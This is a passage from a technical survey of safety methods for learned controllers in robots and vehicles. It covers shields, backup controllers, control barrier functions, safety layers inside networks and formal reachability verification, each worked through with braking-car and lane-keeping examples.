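When a robot at the left bridge tries to cross, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done at the right bridge. Blocking the crossing interferes with a controller that meets the limit, but permitting crossings at both bridges allows the controller that always gets the robot destroyed.

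One compromise is an *optimistic* shield, which assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible in situations that did not arise. It keeps a running total of the extra risk:

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(x_k,u_k) - V_{\min}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $V_{\min}$ is the lowest achievable probability of eventual failure, and $Q_{\min}$ is the same probability after taking action $u_k$. On the cliff, with a limit of 10%, this shield permits ten steps along the edge. At the bridges, it counts an extra risk of $0.5 \cdot 1$ whichever bridge the robot reaches, so it permits both crossings and the total risk exceeds the limit. A *pessimistic* shield, which makes the opposite assumption, always keeps the risk within the limit, but in Heck and colleagues' tests it was about as restrictive as a shield that permits no avoidable risk.

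They therefore propose building a shield gradually, starting with one that permits only the safest actions. After each run, the algorithm considers the decisions that the shield blocked and permits each one only if the worst controller the shield would then allow would still meet the limit. In the bridge example, once the shield permits crossing the left bridge, it keeps blocking the right one. The update has to wait until the run ends, because otherwise the shield could permit whichever bridge the robot had reached.

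On a simulated drone delivery task, a controller trained without regard for safety crashed with probability 24%, above the limit of 20%. A classical shield reduced the crash probability to zero but permitted only 21% of the controller's choices. The shield that compares actions with the safest one permitted every choice, so the crash probability stayed at 24%. The gradually built shield permitted 54% of choices, with a crash probability of 16%. All these results assume that the model's probabilities are correct.

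Other methods learn the risk instead of computing it from a model. *ProSh* (2025) adjusts the network's probabilities over actions to stay within a risk budget, using a learned estimate of future cost. Its guarantee allows the network to exceed the budget by up to $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the error of that estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 0.99. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. This made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with similar task performance.

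### A trusted backup controller

Building a shield requires computing whether each action is safe in each state, which is impractical for many continuous systems. The *simplex* arrangement requires only one trusted way to stay safe, a verified backup controller. A monitor determines whether this backup or an unverified learned controller acts.

At each step, the monitor predicts which states the proposed action could lead to. If the backup could keep the system safe starting from each of those states, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. For the car, the backup can be full braking. The F-16's automatic recovery system worked on a similar principle.

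The proof covers only the backup, the monitor and the model, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. But the backup determines how much of the safe region the network can use. A backup that brakes at half strength has to take over at twice the distance from the wall. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) notes that backup controllers are usually less efficient at the task, so frequent switching lowers performance.

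The monitor has to finish each check before the next action is due. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch describes ModelPlex, a tool that does most of the computation in advance. It turns a formal model of the system into a formula that a computer can quickly evaluate from sensor readings, with a proof that the formula's result agrees with the model.

### Objections to filters

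Every hard guarantee above depends on a model, and Krasowski and colleagues say that their approach does not apply where no suitable model exists. The model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as its predictions include everything the real system might do that affects safety. A braking model, for example, must account for the weakest possible brakes but can leave out the engine's temperature. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends shields to systems whose transition probabilities are known only approximately, and ModelPlex can also produce monitors that detect when the environment stops behaving as the model predicts. The guarantees can still fail if the sensors report the wrong distance to the wall, so the filter also needs verified limits on measurement error.

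The definition of safety may also be weaker than it sounds. Proofs for self-driving cars often rule out only collisions that would be the car's fault, because other drivers can cause collisions that no action by the car could prevent.

A second objection is that filters reduce performance. Mitsch points out that shielding limits learning to options that engineers have already verified, and an overly cautious filter might only let a car stand still at the roadside. But *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not lower the best performance achievable under the safety constraints. A controller trained without taking the filter into account can eventually perform as well as one whose training accounts for the constraints. The theorem does not cover the speed of learning, and training cannot recover reward from safe actions that a filter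 blocks. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, filtered controllers learned about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster, partly because they had fewer actions to explore.

The third objection is that a controller may come to rely on its filter. If the filter corrects every dangerous action without a penalty, training does little to teach the network to avoid such actions. In the quadrotor benchmark, the projection filter still changed 52% of actions after training with SAC. Penalizing interventions lowered this share only to 49% with SAC, but from 46% to 2% with the discrete version of PPO. Mitsch suggests rewarding the controller for its safety margin, so that it learns to stay away from states where the monitor would step in.

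The usual reply is that the filter should stay on permanently. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that the controller should therefore train with the filter it will later run with. In its experiments, this eliminated violations during training, improved final performance and reduced *chattering*, the rapid back-and-forth in a controller's actions that a filter can cause. A controller that rarely needs correction still depends on the filter. If it makes ten decisions a second and the filter changes 0.1% of them, that is 36 corrections an hour.

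## Barrier functions and safety layers inside the network

A safety filter has to work out, many times a second, which actions it can allow. A *control barrier function* reduces that work to checking one inequality. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive in the region where the system should stay and negative outside it. In every state of that region, at least one available action $u$ must satisfy

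$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. A controller that always satisfies the condition keeps $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts inside the safe region never leaves it.

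Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give this theorem for controllers whose actions vary continuously with the state. They also give a converse. If some controller can keep the system inside a bounded region, then $h$ satisfies the condition, provided that a suitable increasing function of $h$ may replace $\alpha h$.

### The braking car

For the car heading towards a wall, take the margin from earlier, $h = d - v^2/10$. It changes at the rate $-v(1+u/5)$, so the condition becomes

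$$u \le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a car 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s has $h = 10$, and its acceleration may be at most $5(0.25 - 1) = -3.75$ m/s². The table shows the limit at other distances for the same speed. The car's acceleration cannot exceed 5 m/s², so a limit of 5 m/s² or more has no effect.

| Distance | $h$ | Limit, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Limit, $\alpha = 2$ |
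|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 50 m | 10 | −3.75 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 | −2.5 | no effect |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 | no effect |
| 140 m | 100 | no effect | no effect |

At $h = 0$ only full braking is allowed, whatever the value of $\alpha$, while at 140 m any action is allowed. Full braking holds the margin constant, so it satisfies the condition whenever $h \ge 0$, and the car always has at least one permitted action.

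### The quadratic program

The filter should change the network's action as little as possible. Most barrier filters assume that the action enters the dynamics linearly, $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, which holds for many robots and vehicles. By the chain rule,

$$\dot h = \nabla h \cdot f(x) + \nabla h \cdot g(x)\,u$$

so the barrier condition is also linear in $u$. Write it as $a^\top u \ge b$, where $a^\top = \nabla h \cdot g$ and $b = -\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot f$. The closest permitted action to the network's proposal $u_{\text{net}}$ then solves

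$$\min_u\; \lVert u - u_{\text{net}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top u \ge b$$

This is a *quadratic program*, which means that it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. If the proposal already meets the constraint, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the shortest correction runs along $a$, at right angles to the boundary, and stops where $a^\top u = b$. Both cases fit into one formula:

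$$u = u_{\text{net}} + \frac{\max(0,\; b - a^\top u_{\text{net}})}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a$$

For the car at 50 m, $a = -4$ and $b = 15$. If the network outputs $u_{\text{net}} = 0$, which holds the car's speed constant, the correction is $(15/16)\cdot(-4) = -3.75$, as before. With several constraints, the correction generally has no such formula, and a numerical solver has to run at every step.

### Choosing α

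Earlier versions of the method required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere in the region. For the car that means $-v(1+u/5) \ge 0$, which only full braking satisfies, so the filter would brake fully even a kilometre from the wall. Mitio Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s requires $\dot h \ge 0$ only on the boundary. A filter built directly on that theorem would do nothing until $h$ reached zero and then brake fully. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) note in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that such a controller is discontinuous and may chatter. The term $-\alpha h$ makes the filter intervene gradually instead.

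A small $\alpha$ makes the filter conservative. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car must slow below 20 m/s once it is within 80 m of the wall, which is twice its stopping distance. With $\alpha = 2$, it can hold that speed until 50 m. The larger value reduces performance less but leaves less room for error, and a digital controller always introduces some error by holding each action for a while.

Suppose the car's action is updated every half second and $\alpha = 2$. At 60 m and 20 m/s the filter permits full acceleration. Half a second later the car is 49.4 m from the wall at 22.5 m/s and needs 50.6 m to stop. The inequality held when the filter checked it but stopped holding as the car sped up, before the next check.

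The barrier condition requires $h$ to rise whenever it is negative, so in principle a system that noise has pushed out of the safe region will return. Ames and colleagues count this among the method's practical advantages. The car cannot benefit from it, because at $h = -2$ and 20 m/s, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition requires a deceleration of 5.25 m/s² and the brakes supply only 5 m/s².

### Actuator limits

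The car's margin works as a barrier function because it already takes the brakes into account. An engineer who used the distance alone, $h = d$, would get $\dot h = -v$, in which the acceleration doesn't appear. No action could then make a difference to whether the condition holds at that moment. Ames and colleagues describe a way round this, which is to apply the condition twice. For the car, define $\nu = \dot h + p_1 h = p_1 d - v$ and require $\dot\nu \ge -p_2 \nu$. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$ this gives

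$$u \le \frac{d}{4} - v$$

At 50 m and 20 m/s the limit is −7.5 m/s², which is more braking than the car can produce. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though the car could stop with 10 m to spare. A car at 100 m and 40 m/s needs 160 m to stop, but the method accepts it as a starting state because it satisfies $\nu \ge 0$.

*Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) points out that actuator limits and the barrier condition may leave no action that satisfies both. Raising $\alpha$ can restore a solution without making the system safe. If the brakes could slow the car at only 3 m/s², a filter that still used $h = d - v^2/10$ with $\alpha = 0.5$ would have no solution at 50 m and 20 m/s. With $\alpha = 0.8$, full braking would satisfy the condition, but the car would need 67 m to stop and have only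 50 m.

The sound remedy is to shrink the region until the actuators can keep the system inside it. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) calls the result an "inner safe set". One way to find such a set is to define $h$ as the worst-moment value from earlier, but for a fixed backup manoeuvre instead of the best possible controller. Ames and colleagues show that under mild assumptions this $h$ is a valid barrier function, and that the backup manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition inside the region.

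*Braking within Barriers* (2025) applies a backup method to vehicles with limited inputs. A poor backup still makes the safe region smaller than it needs to be, so *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines several backups and trains another by reinforcement learning to enlarge the region. This training involves no safety violations.

Wang (2023) writes in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no general and scalable technique exists for designing barrier functions. A neural network can learn one, but the learned function then needs its own proof that it is valid.

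### Safe but stuck

A barrier filter accounts only for the present moment, which can keep a robot from completing its task. Suppose a robot is driving straight toward a goal behind a wide obstacle. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points at the obstacle, which here is all of it, so the robot slows to a halt in front of the obstacle and stays there. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that such stopping points can be stable, so the robot drifts back to them after a small push. A controller trained with the filter in place can learn to go around the obstacle, because standing still earns no reward.

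### CBF-RL: filtering only during training

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, go a step further and use the filter to teach the network, then remove it. During training, the closed formula above corrects every unsafe action before the simulator executes it. The network also receives an extra reward term, which is never positive:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big(a^\top u_{\text{net}} - b,\; 0\big) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{net}} - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

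The first part measures how badly the proposal violates the barrier condition. The rest penalises the size of the correction, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a robot that sets its own velocity is 1 m from an obstacle, with $\alpha = 0.5$. It may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, so if the network outputs 1 m/s, the simulator executes 0.5 m/s. The first part of the reward is −0.5, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the rest is $e^{-1} - 1 \approx -0.63$. If the network output 2 m/s, the motion would be the same but the penalty would be larger, which avoids the aliasing problem described in the previous section.

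Because the simulator moves in discrete steps of length $\Delta t$, Yang and colleagues also bound the resulting error. For a point whose velocity the controller sets directly, they prove that

$$h(q_k) \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h(q_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

where $q_k$ is the position after $k$ steps and $\mu$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as a straight line over one step. The last term disappears as the steps get shorter. The theorem assumes that the filtered system stays in some bounded region and that $\alpha\Delta t$ is at most 1. Yang and colleagues consider steps of up to 0.01 s short enough, and trained their humanoid with 0.005 s.

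The table shows what each ingredient contributes on a simple task, in which a point has to reach a goal in a square world with round obstacles. It gives success rates over 1,000 random test worlds.

| Used in training | Filter on in testing | Filter off in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

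The network trained with the filter but without the extra reward came to depend on the filter, and without it did worse than a network with no safety training at all. The reward term accounts for nearly all of the safe behavior the network learned, since adding the filter raised success only from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 trials. The filter did make training safer and faster. It also seems to have helped under random disturbances of the motion, where the combined method scored 91.7% without a runtime filter, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone.

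### The humanoid tests

Yang and colleagues then trained controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the physical robot without a filter. For obstacles, the barrier function was the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle. The robot changed its speed and direction to avoid a collision even when its velocity command pointed at the obstacle.

For stairs, the barrier function was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The robot climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers and concrete stairs outdoors. It also went up and down stairs with 30 cm risers, where a controller trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. These were demonstrations without a count of failures over many runs, so they do not give a failure rate.

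Some of the reasons for removing the filter are practical. A humanoid has little spare computing power, and noisy position estimates can cause errors in a filter. On the stairs, the robot had no camera view of the terrain and relied on its joint sensors. A runtime filter would have needed the position of the riser, which was available only in simulation.

But the hard guarantee no longer holds without the filter, because the theorem assumes that every action passes through it and doesn't limit what the network proposes on its own. In the navigation test, switching the filter off raised failures from 10 to 73 per 1,000 runs. The network has learned a strong tendency to behave safely, which gives the same level of assurance as training a controller with a penalty.

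Some runs failed even with the filter. The theorem assumes a smooth barrier function, but the one in that test uses only the nearest obstacle or wall, so its slope jumps when a different one becomes the nearest.

Other recent work keeps the filter on after training. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, enforce barrier constraints on a humanoid's learned motions at more than 1,000 checks a second, which weakens the computing-power argument against filters. Their constraints cover collisions, joint limits and balance, and engineers can add new ones after training. A network that relies only on constraints learned in training cannot respond to new ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends training and deploying with the most permissive filter available. In its Safety Gymnasium tests, filtered controllers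 had no violations during training and finally performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

### A projection layer inside the network

The filter can also stay in place permanently as the last layer of the network, so that the output satisfies the constraint before, during and after training. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, do this for several constraints at once. The constraints have the form $b^l(x) \le A(x)\,y \le b^u(x)$, where $y$ is the output and the limits may depend on the input $x$. If the network's raw output is $y_0$, the layer returns

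$$y = y_0 + A^{+}\big[\max(0,\; b^l - A y_0) - \max(0,\; A y_0 - b^u)\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$$

The brackets contain the amount by which each constraint is violated, and $A^{+}$ converts these amounts into a change in the output that corrects exactly those violations. With one constraint, the formula is the same as the barrier filter's.

With more than one constraint, HardNet may not return the closest permitted point. Suppose the constraints are $y_1 \le 1$ and $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$, and the raw output is $(2, 0)$. The closest permitted point is $(1, 0)$, but HardNet returns $(1, 1)$ because it corrects $y_1$ without changing $y_1 + y_2$. This moves the output farther than necessary, but the layer doesn't need a solver.

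The formula works only if every input has at least one permitted output and the rows of $A$ are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more rows than outputs. A car with a single action fits, since the brake limit and the barrier condition are a lower and an upper limit on the same number. A robot with two actions and two obstacles uses up both rows on the obstacles and has none left for limits on its motors. For such cases Min and Azizan describe a second version, HardNet-Cvx, which finds the closest point in any convex set by numerical optimisation. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.)

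Min and Azizan prove that, even with the constraints permanently enforced, a large enough HardNet can approximate as closely as desired any continuous function that obeys them. If the raw output is close to such a function, the corrected output is close too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

The layer was tested on a simulated vehicle that steers around two elliptical obstacles, each with a barrier function. Every network was trained to reduce the cost of whole simulated trajectories, and added its output to that of the same ordinary controller, which was designed without accounting for the obstacles. The violations in the table are of the barrier condition. DC3 is an older method that reduces them by repeated small corrections.

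| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller with barrier filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Network without constraints | 422 | 158 | 0.2 ms |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 16 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet's cost was 45% lower than the conventional filter's, and neither had any violations. The filter only stays close to a controller that does not account for the obstacles, whereas HardNet can produce a path around them. Compared with the penalty method, the guarantee raised the cost by 8%. Part of that increase comes from the barrier condition being stricter than obstacle avoidance requires, since the penalty network also avoided the obstacles in the trajectories that Min and Azizan plot and violated only the barrier condition.

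The safety layer guarantees only that the network's output satisfies the inequalities it was given. The vehicle can still crash if the barrier function does not account for the brakes or if the controller holds each action for too long, even when the output satisfies every inequality.

### Choosing among several safe pieces

A robot facing a pillar can pass on the left or on the right, but halfway between the two it hits the pillar. Its safe actions form two separate pieces, and no single convex set contains both without the collision in the middle. Chung and Kousik designed ShardNet for this situation. It describes the safe actions as a union of *polyhedra*, which are sets with flat sides, and works in three steps:

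1. An ordinary network proposes an action.
2. A second network, the classifier, estimates the distance from the proposal to each polyhedron. The software overrides these estimates in two cases: a polyhedron that already contains the proposal gets the best possible score, and one that is empty in the current state gets the worst.
3. HardNet-Cvx moves the proposal to the nearest point of the polyhedron with the best score.

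A badly trained classifier may make the robot take a longer route, but it cannot cause a violation. As long as at least one polyhedron is non-empty, the software selects a non-empty one, and the final action lies inside it. The proof doesn't depend on the weights of either network.

To keep a system in an invariant set, ShardNet must be given the actions that lead back into that set. Chung and Kousik compute these actions exactly for *piecewise affine* dynamics, which follow a linear formula plus a constant within each of several regions. For example, after half a second at acceleration $u$, the braking car's distance is $d - v/2 - u/8$ and its speed is $v + u/2$.

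The car's recoverable set has the curved boundary $d = v^2/10$, but straight segments can replace the curve. If they join the points on it at 0, 2.5, 5 m/s and so on up to 20 m/s, half a second of full braking takes each corner exactly to the next, so the car can always stay in the slightly smaller set. Between 17.5 and 20 m/s the segment is $d = 3.75v - 35$. For the car at 45 m and 20 m/s, the next state is inside the set if

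$$35 - \frac{u}{8} \ge 3.75\left(20 + \frac{u}{2}\right) - 35$$

which gives $u \le -2.5$. The exact limit, from the previous section, was −2.42. In general, the calculation produces polyhedra of states and actions together, and inserting the current state leaves polyhedra of actions.

Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a double integrator, which is a point whose acceleration is the action, much like the car. The network had to imitate a simple given controller while staying in a non-convex region made of two polyhedra. Training without constraints gave an almost perfect imitation, with a mean squared error of 0.000008, but many of the resulting states lay outside the region. Their earlier method, which retrains an unsafe network until it passes a check, made the network safe but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start and had an error of 0.3.

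### Verifying the value function

The method assumes a known invariant set. Where no explicit description of the set exists, Chung and Kousik learn it as a value network, which classifies a state-action pair as safe or unsafe by the sign of its output. A proof of safety requires the same two conditions as every filter. For each pair the network classifies as safe, the state must satisfy the constraints, and the action must lead to a state that also has a safe action.

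Training starts with ordinary reinforcement learning. A search then looks for state-action pairs that break either condition, and further training corrects the network on those pairs. When the search finds no more, a solver checks the whole range of states and actions. The solver can do this because a network with *ReLU* units, which output the larger of zero and their input, is piecewise affine and can be represented exactly.

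The second condition is hard to check everywhere, since the solver would have to search for a bad pair and, for each candidate, search all the actions that might save it. A helper network therefore supplies an action for each candidate. If the solver finds no pair for which that action fails, the proof is complete. If it finds one, the value network may be wrong or the helper may have missed a good action. An earlier method treated both cases as errors in the value network and shrank the safe set each time. Chung and Kousik first run an exact check on the pair, and if some action would save it, they retrain the helper instead.

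On the double integrator, this produced a verified safe set more than three times as large as the earlier method's, in 113 rounds of repair instead of 444. Chung and Kousik then ran ShardNet controllers from 3,000 starting points for ten steps each. No run using either of the two verified value networks violated a constraint. With the network before repair, 0.667% of runs broke the safety rule and 0.167% reached a state where ShardNet had no permitted action to return. Ten steps is a short test, but the guarantee for the verified networks comes from the proof.

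The value networks had a single hidden layer of 64 units and took only three inputs (position, speed and acceleration), yet the safe pairs still split into 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra. ShardNet also has to solve an optimisation problem for each correction, and it needs a backup controller if the value network is unverified. The repair can fail because fixing one bad pair may create another. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that the solver and the sampling scale poorly with the number of variables, which defeats the purpose of replacing a grid with a neural network.

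## Proving what a neural controller can reach

A trained network needs no filter if someone can prove that its own actions keep the system safe. The usual approach is to over-approximate the set of states the closed loop could reach in the next step, then check that all of them are safe.

For example, let $x$ be a vehicle's sideways distance from the middle of its lane, with the edges of the lane at −1 and 1. The controller is a network with two ReLU units:

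$$x' = x + u(x), \qquad u(x) = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The vehicle can start anywhere in the lane, and we want to know whether it stays there. If $x$ is positive, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0. If $x$ is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$. In both cases $u = -0.5x$, so each step halves $x$ and the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This is easy to see with two units, but with several hundred, software has to find the range by a general method.

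### Exact solvers

One method uses a solver to search for a counterexample, which here is an $x$ between −1 and 1 that puts $x'$ outside the lane. If the solver proves that none exists, the lane is an invariant set. *Satisfiability* solvers look for values that meet logical and arithmetic conditions. *Mixed-integer* solvers find the largest and smallest possible $x'$ under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

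A mixed-integer solver needs one switch variable $s$, equal to 0 or 1, for each ReLU. If the unit's input is $y$ and its output is $z$, the constraints are

$$0 \le z - y \le M s, \qquad 0 \le z \le M(1-s)$$

where $M$ is larger than any value the unit can take. With $s = 0$, the constraints force $z = y$ and allow only values of zero or more. With $s = 1$, they force $z = 0$ and allow only inputs of zero or less. Together the two cases describe the ReLU exactly. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, use this encoding for controllers trained with PPO.

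Once all the switches are set, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. But a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ switch settings, about $10^{90}$. Good solvers rule out most of them without trying each one. Still, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every instance. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that these solvers make little use of graphics processors, and that mixed-integer encodings suit only certain kinds of network, such as fairly shallow ones with ReLU units.

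### Bounding the output instead

*Bound propagation* gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest form computes a separate interval for each quantity. In the example, $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and both ReLU outputs lie in $[0, 1]$, so $u$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and $x'$ in $[-1.5, 1.5]$. This range is correct, but it extends beyond the lane, so it doesn't prove that $x'$ stays inside. The upper end combines $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, although the network outputs −0.5 when $x = 1$, because separate intervals don't record how the action depends on the state.

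A *linear relaxation* keeps some of that connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input $y$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $h$, then

$$\alpha\, y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{h}{h-l}\,(y - l)$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the range of $y$ does not cross zero, the ReLU is simply 0 or $y$ and needs no approximation.

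In the example $l = -1$ and $h = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the lines are

$$0.5x \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le 0.5x + 0.5, \qquad -0.5x \le \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le -0.5x + 0.5$$

To find an upper bound on $x'$, we use the lower line for the first unit, because its weight is negative, and the upper line for the second:

$$x' \;\le\; x - 0.5\,(0.5x) + 0.5\,(-0.5x + 0.5) \;=\; 0.5x + 0.25$$

This is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals 0.75. The lower bound is −0.75 by symmetry. The next state therefore lies in $[-0.75, 0.75]$, which is inside the lane, so by induction the vehicle never leaves.

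For a network with many layers, the software works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's units, replaces each unit with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its weight, and rewrites the result in terms of the layer before. It repeats these steps until the expression contains only the network's input. The lines depend on the range of each unit's input, which the software finds by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

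The slope $\alpha$ affects how tight the bounds are. In the example, a slope of 0 gives $[-1, 1]$, which is only just tight enough for a proof, and a slope of 1 gives the exact range, $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Every permitted slope gives valid bounds, so a poor choice can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In larger networks, the bounds are usually somewhat loose even with the best slopes. The bounds are also differentiable, so they can guide training.

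### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the region and bound each part separately. Splitting the lane at 0 removes all the error in the example. Between 0 and 1 neither ReLU's input changes sign, so the relaxation is exact and gives $[0, 0.5]$. The other half gives $[-0.5, 0]$.

Splitting also narrows the range computed with plain intervals, from $[-1.5, 1.5]$ to $[-1, 1]$ with two halves and to $[-0.55, 0.55]$ with ten equal pieces on each side of zero.

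*Branch and bound* repeats this step where needed. α,β-CROWN usually begins with a gradient-based search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it bounds the whole region in a single pass, and if that is inconclusive, it starts splitting. It drops each piece for which the bounds prove the property and cuts the remaining pieces in two. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier stops when no pieces are left, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out, in which case the result is "unknown".

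The simplest rule is to cut the region's longest side. Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply the length of each side by the size of the corresponding variable's coefficient in the linear bound, then cut the side with the largest product. But with many state variables, even good cuts may not be enough. Cutting the region in half along each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces, and cutting every piece the same way produces nearly 17 million.

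For larger networks, verifiers therefore often split on a ReLU unit instead. One case assumes the unit's input is positive and the other assumes it is negative. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for including these assumptions in the bounds. Splitting on every unit would amount to the same search over switch settings that an exact solver performs, but good bounds settle most cases long before that. The two approaches also overlap, since α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

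### From one step to many

To follow the closed loop over $K$ steps, a verifier can use the computed range after each step as the starting region for the next. If none of the $K$ ranges includes an unsafe state, the verified horizon is at least $K$. Each range also inherits the errors of the previous ones, as the lane example shows:

| Steps | True range | Linear relaxation, slope 0.5 | Separate intervals |
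|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.75 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.56 | ±2.3 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±0.24 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±0.06 | ±58 |

After ten steps, the relaxation's range is 58 times too wide. This does not prevent the safety proof here, because the controller pulls the vehicle towards the middle faster than the error grows. With separate intervals, the error grows faster. If the lane extended from −10 to 10 and the vehicle still started between −1 and 1, intervals would prove the first five steps safe but not the sixth, although the vehicle would always be safe.

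With several state variables, the shape of the computed set can add error even if the rest of the calculation is exact. Suppose the state of a two-variable system starts somewhere in a square and rotates by 45° around the origin at every step. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box that contains it is about 1.4 times as wide as the original square. If the verifier stores only this box, it must rotate the whole box at the next step and enclose it in an even larger one. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide.

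Verifiers reduce this error in several ways. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses sets with curved boundaries defined by polynomials. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, combines the network's linear bounds with polynomial approximations of the system's motion, including the motion between control decisions. A verifier can also bound several steps as one function, which makes the rotation exact, but the larger function is generally harder to bound. It can also divide the starting region and follow each piece separately, as CROWN-Reach did with 1,024 pieces for a quadrotor with twelve state variables.

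### Proofs for unlimited time

In the lane example, one step is enough to prove safety for all time, because the computed range lies inside the starting region. Most systems move through other states first. Bacci and colleagues therefore compute sets $X_1, X_2, \dots$ from a starting set $X_0$ until

$$X_k \subseteq X_0 \cup X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1}$$

As in Kresse and colleagues' proof, the system can't reach any new states after this *fixed point*, so it is safe forever if none of the sets includes an unsafe state. Bacci and colleagues describe this as the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a dynamical system safe for unlimited time.

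The shape of the sets can affect whether the calculation reaches a fixed point. In one of Bacci and colleagues' tasks, a network controls a car that follows another car travelling at 28 m/s. Ten times a second, it chooses between accelerating and braking. Boxes bound the two cars' positions separately, which discards information about the distance between them, and the computed set soon includes a collision. Octagons also bound sums and differences of variables, including the distance between the cars. But both cars keep moving along the road, so each new set contains positions that no earlier set did, and the calculation never ends. The researchers solved both problems with a shape they designed by hand for this task, which bounds the distance and relative speed but ignores absolute position.

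Bacci and colleagues trained 22 networks for the car, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and allowed up to five minutes per proof. The method proved 20 of them safe. On average it reached a fixed point after 467 steps, or about 47 seconds of driving. When the sensor readings could be off by up to 0.05, it proved only five networks safe. The researchers interpret this drop as a loss of safety, but their procedure cannot distinguish an unsafe network from one whose computed sets are too wide or take too long to reach a fixed point. On a cart-pole task, where the network balances a pole on a moving cart, the method proved four of six networks safe with a control interval of 0.001 s and three of six with 0.02 s.

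### An "unknown" verdict does not mean danger

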